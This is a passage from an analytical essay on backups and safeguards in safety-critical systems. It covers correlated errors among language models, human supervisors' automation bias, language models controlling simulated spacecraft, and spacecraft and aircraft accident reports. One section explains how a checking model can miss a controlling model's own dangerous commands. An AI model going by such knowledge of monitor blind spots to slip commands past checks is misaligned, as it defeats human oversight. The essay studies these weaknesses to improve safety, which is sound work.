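Several other experiments have found that AI models tend to be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had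 an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

Adding more models to a panel doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size *n* and the average correlation *φ* between its members' errors:

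*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)*

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may come from the task itself, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagree about such sentences.

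Most of these models are now old, but newer ones fail together too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. That is more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict. Those 17 problems are worth checking by hand, because an error in the answer key would look the same as an error that every model made.

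*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a serious objection to the idea that AI models have become copies of one another. It shows that much of the excess agreement between models disappears, or even reverses, once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. Like the separate programming teams in the earlier example, models can fail together without sharing a mistake. This helps explain the agreement but does little to reassure someone choosing a backup, because if two controllers both fail in the hardest situations, the craft is lost whether the cause was shared training or a hard problem. If the cause is difficulty, buying the second model from another company looks like a worse remedy, since it won't make the situation any easier.

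A second model is useful when it flags a command as dangerous, but its approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose an AI controller proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and a checking model misses one in ten dangerous commands in a standard test. The designer might expect one dangerous command to get through in every 10,000 decisions. If the checker misses six in ten of the dangerous commands this controller proposes, the true figure is six in 10,000. Designers should therefore test a checker on the controller's own mistakes. On the supply craft, a short program that enforces a speed limit would be a better check than a second language model, because enforcing the limit doesn't require understanding the situation.

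### A person as backup

Designers often rely on a person to take over when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill. They also lose track of what the plant is doing, because even a motivated person can't pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display that barely changes. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

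This was an argument from experience and earlier research, and other psychologists spent the following decades testing parts of it. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of the experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the work it did, from gathering information, through analysing it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. More automation went with:

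- better performance while the automation worked
- a lighter workload
- worse performance after the automation failed
- less awareness of the situation.

The harm was greatest when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to telling them what to do. An operator who sees on a display that a tank is filling too fast still has to work out what to do, and so stays in practice. If the system recommends closing a valve, the operator only has to approve it. The FAA's advice to stop at level 4 on the ten-level scale leaves the final action to a person, but level 4 is already in the riskier range because the machine suggests what to do.

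Eighteen experiments is a modest number, and many of the volunteers were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they didn't find the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study wasn't a proper test of the effect, so it's unclear how far the laboratory result applies to well-trained crews, who work in teams and practise for emergencies. Such crews are probably less vulnerable than a student who learned the task an hour earlier, but most people who supervise AI agents won't have a nuclear operator's training.

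People also have to take over quickly enough for an override to work. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control of a car, usually in a simulator. On average, they took a little under three seconds. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The average is encouraging for a car on a clear road, but it measures only how soon drivers responded, and they may have needed longer to understand the situation well enough to do the right thing.

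Experiments with AI advisers suggest that expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced readers classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were about 80% and 20%. The radiologists knew how to read the scans and had all the time they needed, so only the suggestion itself hindered them. However, no real patients were at stake, and the radiologists might have been more careful in a clinic.

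Bainbridge's point about fading skills also has some recent support. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before its introduction and about 22% of the time in the months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, but the drop is large enough to justify a randomised trial.

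Spacecraft operators could run into the same problem. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe SpaceHMchat, a language-model assistant for diagnosing power faults on large fleets of satellites. They rule out full autonomy and keep people in control. They tested the assistant on data from a hardware replica of a satellite power system and report over 90% precision in locating faults. They plan for junior staff to handle most routine cases by chatting with the assistant, without needing to understand the methods behind its answers, and for senior experts to handle the hard ones.

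This saves a lot of expert time, which fleets of thousands of satellites will need. But if the assistant names the wrong fault, the junior employee who reads the answer may not know enough to doubt it. Future senior experts will also have spent their early careers reading the assistant's answers. The operator could reduce both risks by having junior staff diagnose a sample of faults themselves before they see the assistant's answer.

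### Language models at the controls

OrbitTAMP and Takubo and colleagues' system both keep conventional software between the language model and the thrusters. Other researchers have let the model choose the commands directly, so far in simulation. Early tests used models such as Llama 2 (2023) to command thrust in simulated orbital transfers and lunar landings. Other tests took place in the video game Kerbal Space Program.

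Jain and Linares (2026), in *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on four control problems. Two of them involved spacecraft. In one, the model chose the angle of the thrust that raises a craft to a higher orbit. In the other, it chose the torques that stop a craft from tumbling. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program describes the craft's state in words and numbers, along with the target, the time available and the limits of the actuators.
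2. The model writes an explanation and a sequence of commands.
3. Another program extracts the numbers, and a simulator applies them.

The model first learned from an expert controller's examples and then improved by trial and error. Jain and Linares report that this training produced workable controllers for simple and more complex systems. That is impressive for a model built to produce text, but conventional controllers already stop satellites from tumbling and are far easier to analyse.

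The main attraction is that an operator could read the model's explanation for firing a thruster. However, Jain and Linares note that the model learned to write these explanations in training, rather than through a reasoning ability that emerged by itself. A plausible explanation is therefore little evidence that the command after it is right. The model also issues several commands at a time, so one bad answer could affect the craft for longer than one bad command would.

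*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) gave language models a different job, deciding what to do about faults. Its ten scenarios were based on missions from student design projects, mostly in space but including a group of underwater vehicles. Each scenario gave the signal delay, the time available and a description of the problem, and the model had to pick from a fixed list of actions. Three models each answered every scenario six times, three of those times at a setting that makes answers more varied.

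| Model | Correct decisions at the less varied setting |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-A22B | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 10 |
| A rule that always picks the most cautious action | 0 of 10 |

The models made two kinds of mistake. The first was to fix a problem that the craft should have tolerated. In one scenario, the clocks in a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter had begun to drift. Llama and Qwen chose to correct them at once, although the correction would have taken eight minutes and lost more science than the drift did. The second was to tolerate a problem that needed a response. When a buoy on a sea on Saturn's moon Titan had 10% less power than it needed, DeepSeek chose to continue the full science programme. An authority limit would help more with the second mistake, since a simple circuit can turn off instruments when power runs low but can't determine whether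 a clock correction is worth eight minutes of science.

The models' average confidence was 0.82 when they were wrong and 0.84 when they were right, so a spacecraft couldn't use it to decide when to call for help. The researchers recommend taking a majority vote over several answers, but this will rarely help if the answers come from the same model. At the less varied setting, a model's repeated answers agreed about 99% of the time, so a wrong answer would usually win the vote.

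Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models. A model that got eight right could have a true accuracy on similar scenarios of anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and one that got five right could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The cautious rule's score of zero is also odd, because safe mode is the usual response to a fault on a real spacecraft and has saved many missions. Since the most cautious action is never right in these scenarios, they can't test whether a model will stop and wait when it should.

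The paper also presents an average response time of just under two seconds as evidence that such models could work on board. But the models ran on a cloud service, so the timing doesn't show that a radiation-hardened spacecraft computer could run a 70-billion-parameter model at anything like that speed.

All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a leading proprietary model. Today's best models would probably do better, especially on the clock scenario, where the answer depends on comparing two costs. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now. Even ten correct answers out of ten would show very little about a model's reliability.

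Language models can also help build a controller without flying the spacecraft themselves. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), Jain and Linares had Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, run the experiments needed to train two small controllers, one for meeting another spacecraft and one for docking while staying out of a forbidden zone. The language model could change only certain training settings, not the simulated physics or the scoring. Jain and Linares then retrained the best version from several random starting points to check that its performance wasn't due to luck. The docking controller stayed out of the forbidden zone every time, while a random search over the same settings found no acceptable controller.

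This gives the language model no authority over the craft during flight. The model's mistakes could still reach orbit as design errors in the trained controller, but engineers would have months to look for them. For that reason, this experiment is the most promising of these, although it too took place only in simulation.

### Rare failures and short experiments

A 1986 experiment measured how often 27 programs, written separately by students, failed together. The results showed that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. But they can't be used to estimate how often two flight computers will fail together, because those failures may be too rare for any test to count, as Butler and Finelli argued.

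Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs were equivalent to about twenty years of service, if the radar saw something unusual every ten minutes. That is a large test by most standards, but by the rule for clean tests, a program that passed it could still fail on up to three inputs in a million. Most laboratories would not detect a backup failing at that rate.

Experiments on people are harder because each volunteer provides only one realistic trial. The driving studies found that people respond faster after their first takeover. Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour, whereas a night-shift operator may wait five years for a failure. The long wait probably makes the operator slower than the volunteer, and professional training and knowledge of the plant probably make the operator faster, but nobody can say in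 general which effect is larger.

Tests of AI controllers contain only the faults that the test writers thought of. The writers know the fault in each scenario and list the possible responses, but a controller facing a real fault isn't given a list. Adding more scenarios of this kind will make the scores more precise without removing these limitations.

Organisations can get better evidence by testing the backup where it will be used. The fault tree for the water plant was based on the assumption that an operator misses one alarm in ten. The manager could check this by triggering the alarm without warning, at random times over several years, with the valve set up so that the drill doesn't cut off the town's water. If the operators respond correctly to 30 drills in a row, the manager can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about one alarm in ten. This result is modest, but it applies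 to the operators, shifts and alarm that the plant relies on.

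## Spacecraft accident reports

A rocket's backup computer may get its first realistic test during a launch. When that test goes badly, an official board usually spends months investigating why. One of the best-known reports is the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), which covers the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited.

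### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling the nozzles of its main engine and two boosters. A main computer commanded the nozzles, using angles and speeds from a guidance unit with its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and processor. The rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, and the main computer would switch to the backup if the active unit reported a failure.

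Ariane 5's guidance software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit on the launch pad by working out which way was down and which way was north. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, because the program would treat the rocket's motion as sensor error, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for "commonality". The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

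On 4 June 1996, the following happened:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment program in the backup unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was much larger than the programmers had expected.
2. The program tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number didn't fit, and this raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong.
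3. The backup unit did what its specification required after any exception. It reported a failure, saved a record of the error and shut down its processor.
4. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same.
5. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data about the error. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
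6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore it apart, and its self-destruct system then worked as designed.

Searchers found both guidance units among the wreckage. Investigators read the units' memories and reproduced the failure in simulation, so there is very little doubt about the sequence of events.

The engineers had known that conversions like this could fail, and had protected four of the seven variables they found at risk. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal variable, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked that variable against a trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance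 unit's specification.

Unlike Cassini's list of exemptions, this decision was hard for reviewers to find. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the three variables unprotected. The board concluded that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

Nothing in flight used the result of the failed conversion, so the rocket would probably have flown normally if the program had ignored the exception and continued. The board wrote that "it was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal." A guidance unit that shuts down in flight can't restart, because it has lost track of which way the rocket is pointing.

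Shutting down a broken processor makes sense when an identical backup is ready to take over, because the broken one might otherwise send out bad data. The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". But when the cause is a design error, the rule shuts down both units, as it did on flight 501, even though their hardware was working.

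An authority limit on the nozzles would not have been enough. The main computer could have rejected the diagnostic data with a simple check, since a large rocket can't turn that far in a fraction of a second. But it would then have had no information to steer by, and the board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped. The useful protections applied earlier, before data reached the main computer. The board recommended switching off the alignment program at lift-off, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, adds an older rule of safe design, that a program should report errors in a form that can't be mistaken for data.

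### The rule that software is faulty until shown correct

The board found that Ariane's engineers assumed software was correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board thought they should instead assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

This goes further than the US military handbook's default for fault trees, because the board also wanted changes in the design. It wanted engineers to identify critical software in detail, confine the effects of an exception to the task that raised it, and plan backups for software errors as well as broken parts. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also recommends reviewing all the flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values it receives from other equipment. The board wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments for a design, rather than only confirm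 that someone had done the checks.

The rule's weak point is the word "demonstrate", because a team could follow the best practice of its day, declare its software correct and again leave out the backup. The Ariane team used methods that the board largely respected, and the board's report praises the programme's engineering and documentation. Tests can't show that a program will almost never fail, so designers should keep planning for errors in critical software even after it has passed every check.

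Better testing would probably have caught this error. The supplier had tested the guidance unit for harsher conditions than it was likely to meet on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers had also simulated the whole flight many times. They had planned to include the real guidance units in these simulations, but decided in 1992 to use software imitations instead. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

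### Mars Polar Lander and the touchdown signal

Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999, had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or the thrust might have tipped it over. Nobody on Earth could send that command in time, so the designers gave a signal from the landing legs the authority to stop the engines. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, explains how a false signal probably stopped the engines too early.

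Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. Engineers knew about this, but according to Leveson the software requirements didn't mention it. The program accepted any signal that lasted two readings in a row, and ground tests showed that most false signals lasted that long.

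The program was meant to ignore touchdown signals until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. It didn't act on any before then, but it kept the earlier false signal in memory and shut off the engines at 40 metres. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

So one stored signal could irreversibly shut down the engines, even though the program was already using an altitude of 40 metres. The program could prevent this by erasing any stored signal at 40 metres, so that only a new one can stop the engines. This is safer than requiring the altitude to be close to zero before the engines stop, because if the altitude were wrong by a few metres, the engines might keep firing after landing and tip the craft over. Erasing the signal also takes very little code and doesn't rely on a second sensor.

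After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree for the descent that included this failure, a premature touchdown signal. The team had no concerns after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, but the reviewers were relying on an account of what the code was supposed to do. The team's final report is dated two days before the landing.

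The cause is not certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL considered 33 possible failures and found seven plausible, including a hole in the heat shield and a landing on ground too steep or rocky to survive. The board had little doubt that premature engine shutdown was the cause, but there is no proof like the kind Ariane's investigators got from the recovered guidance units.

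### Nauka and the missing override

On 29 July 2021, the International Space Station's controllers had no timely way to stop a set of thrusters attached to it, even though a radio command takes almost no time to reach the station, which orbits only about 400 km up.

Nauka, a Russian laboratory module with a mass of about 20 tonnes, had been docked with the station for three hours when its thrusters began to fire. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) quotes the Russian explanation that a brief software failure had led the module to carry out a command to withdraw.

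Controllers had not yet set up a way to command Nauka through the station, so the module could take commands only directly from ground stations in Russia. It wouldn't pass over one for another 70 minutes. The American flight director, Zebulon Scoville, described what followed in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted. Controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, to push the other way. When that seemed too weak, they also fired the thrusters on a docked cargo craft. After about 15 minutes Nauka's thrusters died down, reportedly because they had run out of propellant. The station, which has a mass of more than 400 tonnes, had turned one and a half times.

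The crew was never in danger, according to Scoville, and the station appeared undamaged. But an override that takes 70 minutes to arrive cannot stop a fault that lasts 15 minutes. Nauka's fuel supply limited the harm, though nobody had chosen the amount as a safeguard. With full tanks, the thrusters could have fired for much longer.

The strength of the backup also mattered, as it did with the supply craft in the earlier example. Scoville wrote that Nauka had better leverage on the station than Zvezda's thrusters did, and that the station had "brought a knife to a gun fight". Fortunately, the cargo craft was docked where its thrusters had more leverage.

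An interlock like the one on the water plant's dosing pump would have been a simple precaution. A switch in the docking mechanism could cut power to the thruster valves once the module was firmly attached, and controllers could restore power after testing their command link. The interlock would act only after docking, so it wouldn't interfere with the approach. It would have stopped the thrusters whatever the reason for the bad command.

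### Chandrayaan-2 and Chandrayaan-3

India's space agency, ISRO, lost its Chandrayaan-2 lander in a crash on the Moon in September 2019. Days before the launch of Chandrayaan-3 in July 2023, ISRO's chairman, S. Somanath, said the agency had replaced a "success-based design" with a "failure-based design". Rediff's *ISRO opts for 'failure-based' design for Chandrayaan-3* (2023) reports his explanation.

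The engines that slowed Chandrayaan-2's lander produced more thrust than expected, and errors in its path built up. The lander had to turn quickly to correct them, but its software limited how fast it could turn "because we never expected such high rates to come", Somanath said. The lander was also aiming for a site only 500 metres square, and it kept speeding up to reach that site when already close to the ground.

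K. Sivan, ISRO's chairman at the time of the crash, gave a slightly different account in Science Chronicle's *What helped Vikram lander to soft-land on the moon*. He said the guidance program couldn't handle the excess thrust and commanded full thrust when it should have commanded half. He believed that avoiding any one of three errors, in the engines, the guidance or the turning limit, would have saved the lander. In a later talk described in NYU Tandon's *When all the windows align*, Somanath also mentioned motors that responded too slowly to commands. With no wreckage to examine, ISRO's engineers worked out what had happened from years of simulation. All three accounts include the unexpected thrust and the limit on turning.

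That limit restricted how fast the guidance program could turn the lander, and it is a counterexample to the idea that less authority is always safer. Its designers had chosen a value that was adequate if everything else went roughly to plan. When something else went wrong, the lander needed to turn faster than the limit allowed. When designers limit a controller's authority, they should therefore consider what it will need during a recovery as well as how much damage it could do.

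Between them, Somanath and Sivan listed these changes for Chandrayaan-3, along with corrections to the engines and the guidance program:

| Change | Problem it was meant to cover |
|---|---|
| A landing area of about 4 km by 2.5 km | The lander comes down far from its target |
| More fuel | It has to fly to another site |
| No software restriction on turning | It needs large corrections late in the descent |
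| Extra sensors | One of them fails |
| Stronger legs, and tests at a vertical speed of 3 m/s instead of 2 | It lands too fast |
| Solar panels on more of its surfaces | It comes to rest facing the wrong way |

ISRO also simulated failures of sensors, engines, algorithms and calculations. Most of the physical changes would help whatever the cause of a failure. A landing area 40 times larger leaves more room for navigation errors, whether they come from a weak engine, a bad sensor or an undiscovered bug. Legs that can survive a landing at 3 metres per second can absorb more than twice the energy of a landing at 2 metres per second.

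These protections made the lander about 250 kg heavier. Chandrayaan-3 could carry the extra weight because, unlike Chandrayaan-2, it didn't have to carry a new orbiter. The earlier team had a tighter weight limit, which may explain some of what looks like overconfidence.

Chandrayaan-3 landed safely in August 2023. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the new approach contributed, because ISRO had also fixed the specific faults that destroyed Chandrayaan-2's lander, and those fixes alone might have been enough.

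### When the safeguard causes the accident

Designers who expect failures add checks for them, but a check can be wrong. Four months before Chandrayaan-3's landing, the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander because the software rejected data from a working sensor.

The lander's software continually estimated the lander's altitude and compared the estimate with measurements from a sensor. If the two differed too much, a filter discarded the measurement. ispace (2023) explained that it had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke. On the way to the landing site, the lander passed over a crater rim about 3 km high, and the measured altitude jumped by about that much when the ground suddenly dropped away. According to Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, the sensor was a laser rangefinder and its reading was correct. The filter discarded that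 reading and the ones that followed.

The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, when its estimated altitude was zero but its true altitude was about 5 km. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel. A fall from 5 km on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at more than 120 metres per second.

ispace traced the error partly to a decision to change the landing site after it had completed a major design review in February 2021. Its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route. This matters because the route determines whether the filter is a good idea. Suppose the rangefinder gives a false 3 km jump on one descent in 100. On a route over flat ground, every such jump is false, and the filter is right to reject it. On a route that always crosses a 3 km cliff, there are about 100 real jumps for each false one, and the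 filter is wrong 99% of the time. A good safeguard can become a dangerous one without anybody changing a line of code, much as Ariane 4's software did on Ariane 5.

The accident is a good argument against assuming that a sensor has failed whenever it gives a surprising reading. It is a weaker argument against the Ariane board's rule, because the ispace filter rejected the sensor's readings but still used the software's estimate, which engineers following the rule would also have doubted. When two sources disagree and there is no way to tell which is right, a lander needs a third, such as a second altimeter of another kind. The filter could also be improved without new hardware. If a rejected sensor's readings keep falling smoothly at the rate the lander is descending, the sensor is probably working, and the filter should accept it again.

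Caution alone did not help here. Descending slowly is the right response for a lander that may be about to touch the ground, but it uses fuel the whole time, so the lander cannot safely wait in that state.

Onboard safeguards helped cause the loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon. It launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost contact with it the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to "many erroneous on-board fault management actions" combined with an error in pointing the solar panels. NPR (2026), which obtained the board's findings through a freedom-of-information request, puts the mission's cost at $72 million.

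The pointing error was in safe mode, which was supposed to rescue the spacecraft. Safe mode used a stored value with the wrong sign, so it turned the solar panels away from the Sun. The threshold for the overvoltage protection was also too low, so the protection triggered four times when there was no overvoltage. An expert had worked out the right threshold before launch, but the correction never got into the software. Because of a bug, the response to these false alarms failed to stop the safe mode commands, so two sets of commands to move the panels ran at once and the computer rebooted. The power system also reset itself several times, and the probe eventually lost power.

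The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these problems, given enough time. It criticised the design for giving two authorities control over entry into safe mode. It also found that engineers had adapted a fault-protection design meant for a spacecraft with spare units to one without them. No one had tested panel pointing end to end with the final software, a test that should have revealed the wrong sign.

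Safe mode is also software, and designers should doubt it at least as much as the rest, because the spacecraft depends on it when other things have already gone wrong. Trailblazer's safe mode could have included a simple check of whether the panels were producing power after the probe had turned them towards the Sun. If they weren't, the probe could have tried turning them the other way.

### What five losses had in common

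Leveson studied the official reports on five spacecraft accidents between 1996 and 1999, looking for causes beyond the immediate technical ones. The table gives the error in each accident and a belief that made it harder to catch.

| Mission | What went wrong | What people took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Both guidance units shut down | Software that worked on Ariane 4 would work again |
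| SOHO, a solar observatory | Operators changed their procedures, then turned off the wrong gyroscope | They could recover from safe mode, as they had before |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Software on the ground gave thruster data in imperial units, and the craft flew too low | Navigating to Mars was routine |
| Milstar, a military satellite | A mistyped constant made the launch rocket's upper stage lose control, leaving the satellite in a useless orbit | Mature software needed little further checking |
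| Mars Polar Lander | A false signal probably stopped the engines | The program ignored early touchdown signals |

SOHO's operators regained contact after four months. The other four missions failed.

Leveson found complacency in all five cases, and thinks it led to most of the other problems. In the Milstar launch, for example, the instruments should have detected the Earth's rotation while the rocket was on the launch pad, but the software reported a roll rate of zero. An engineer at the site noticed, left a voicemail with the company that had written the software and emailed a supervisor, who was on holiday. Nobody who knew enough to understand the problem spoke to her, and the launch went ahead. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring the software since 1994, because the software was stable and had caused no trouble.

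Four of the five accidents involved software that the mission didn't need, or that was running when it didn't need to be. The constant on the Milstar launch belonged to a filter that engineers had found unnecessary but kept for "consistency". Ariane's alignment program was kept for nearly the same reason. Mars Polar Lander's program began reading the leg sensors early to avoid a sudden rise in the computer's workload. Removing such functions is probably the easiest of Leveson's remedies, although she accepts that changing working software can introduce errors.

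To support her objection that redundancy adds complexity, Leveson also cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Both versions worked perfectly in flight tests, and all the software problems came from the program that managed the redundancy. Trailblazer's fault protection caused similar problems.

She goes too far when she argues that the safe use of software in one system provides no information about its safety in another. Ariane 4's flights showed that the guidance program could handle vibration, timing and communication with the main computer, as it would also have to on Ariane 5, but not whether it could handle horizontal speeds that Ariane 4 never reached. Anyone who reuses software needs to know which conditions have changed, and the Ariane partners made that harder to determine when they left the new trajectory out of the specification.

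Leveson rightly complains that several of the reports blamed software but hardly looked into how it was developed. JPL's report lists specific mechanical problems as possible failures, such as a ruptured propellant line, but also has the general entry "flight software fails to execute properly". She compares this to an entry saying that the hardware fails, which would not help a designer. A more useful entry would name the dangerous action, as STPA does.

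### What the reports leave out

An accident report can prove that a type of failure is possible. After flight 501, no analyst could reasonably call it incredible that two identical computers would fail within a tenth of a second of each other. But these reports cover only accidents, so they can't show how often the same assumptions did no harm.

Ariane 4 used the same type of guidance unit, but the unprotected conversion never caused a failure because the rocket's trajectory kept the converted value within the limit by some margin. If Ariane 5 had climbed in the same way, the assumption would still have been there, but no accident report would have described it.

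The missing successes affect Leveson's comparison too. Suppose that 100 missions fly and five fail, and that four of the five failures had unnecessary software. Whether such software is dangerous depends on the 95 missions that succeeded:

| Successful missions with unnecessary software | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 95 | 4 of 44, or 9.1% | 1 of 56, or 1.8% |
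| 76 of 95 | 4 of 80, or 5% | 1 of 20, or 5% |

The five accident reports can't show how much risk unnecessary software adds, though there are good engineering reasons to think it adds some. The reports would read the same whether missions with unnecessary software failed five times as often as missions without it or equally often. Complacency is even harder to judge, because a team that skips a check looks complacent only after a crash and may look efficient if the mission succeeds.

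Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* analyses 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 85% of them the software produced a wrong output, and in the rest it stopped or lagged badly. Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, and that restarting the computer would have been an unreliable remedy. A backup that relies on the usual watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has gone silent, would therefore miss most of these incidents.

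But 85% is a share of the incidents in the collection, so a designer can't use it to estimate how likely a program is to go wrong. Crashes that a quick restart fixed probably caused little harm and left little record, so the true share of silent failures may be higher. Prokop also acknowledges that some of the categories are matters of judgement. The dataset lists Ariane 5 among the incidents that extra code would not have prevented, although a few lines to protect the conversion would have kept the guidance units running.

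Accident reports probably also make safeguards look worse than they are. Investigators study a filter that rejects good data and causes a lander to crash, but engineers may only log, or never notice, a filter that prevents a crash by rejecting bad data. The ispace accident therefore can't show whether landers are safer with such filters.

Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it was. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have caught the error, but hard to prove that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. The Ariane reviews dealt with thousands of potential problems, and the board admitted that errors like the one that caused the failure are not easy to spot. To measure how dangerous unprotected conversions are, someone would have to count those in the software of rockets that reached orbit, where nobody had a reason to look for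 them.

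## Accident reports from aircraft, radiotherapy and computer operations

Hindsight is less of a problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing engineers had asked about its most dangerous weaknesses in emails years before two of the aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

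### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engines tend to push the nose up, and the pilot's control column feels lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder. MCAS operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

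The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed conditions that airliners rarely meet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that test pilots found the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the heads of the programme approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

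The fourfold increase in movement is larger than the change in its effect at the moment of activation. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that the stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further to get the same result. But the stabilizer stays where MCAS puts it, and an aircraft with its nose down speeds up. The force on a tilted surface rises with roughly the square of the speed, so a stabilizer set at 220 knots exerts nearly twice as much force at 300.

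The movement also lasted longer. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees a second, 0.6 degrees takes about two seconds and 2.5 degrees takes about nine.

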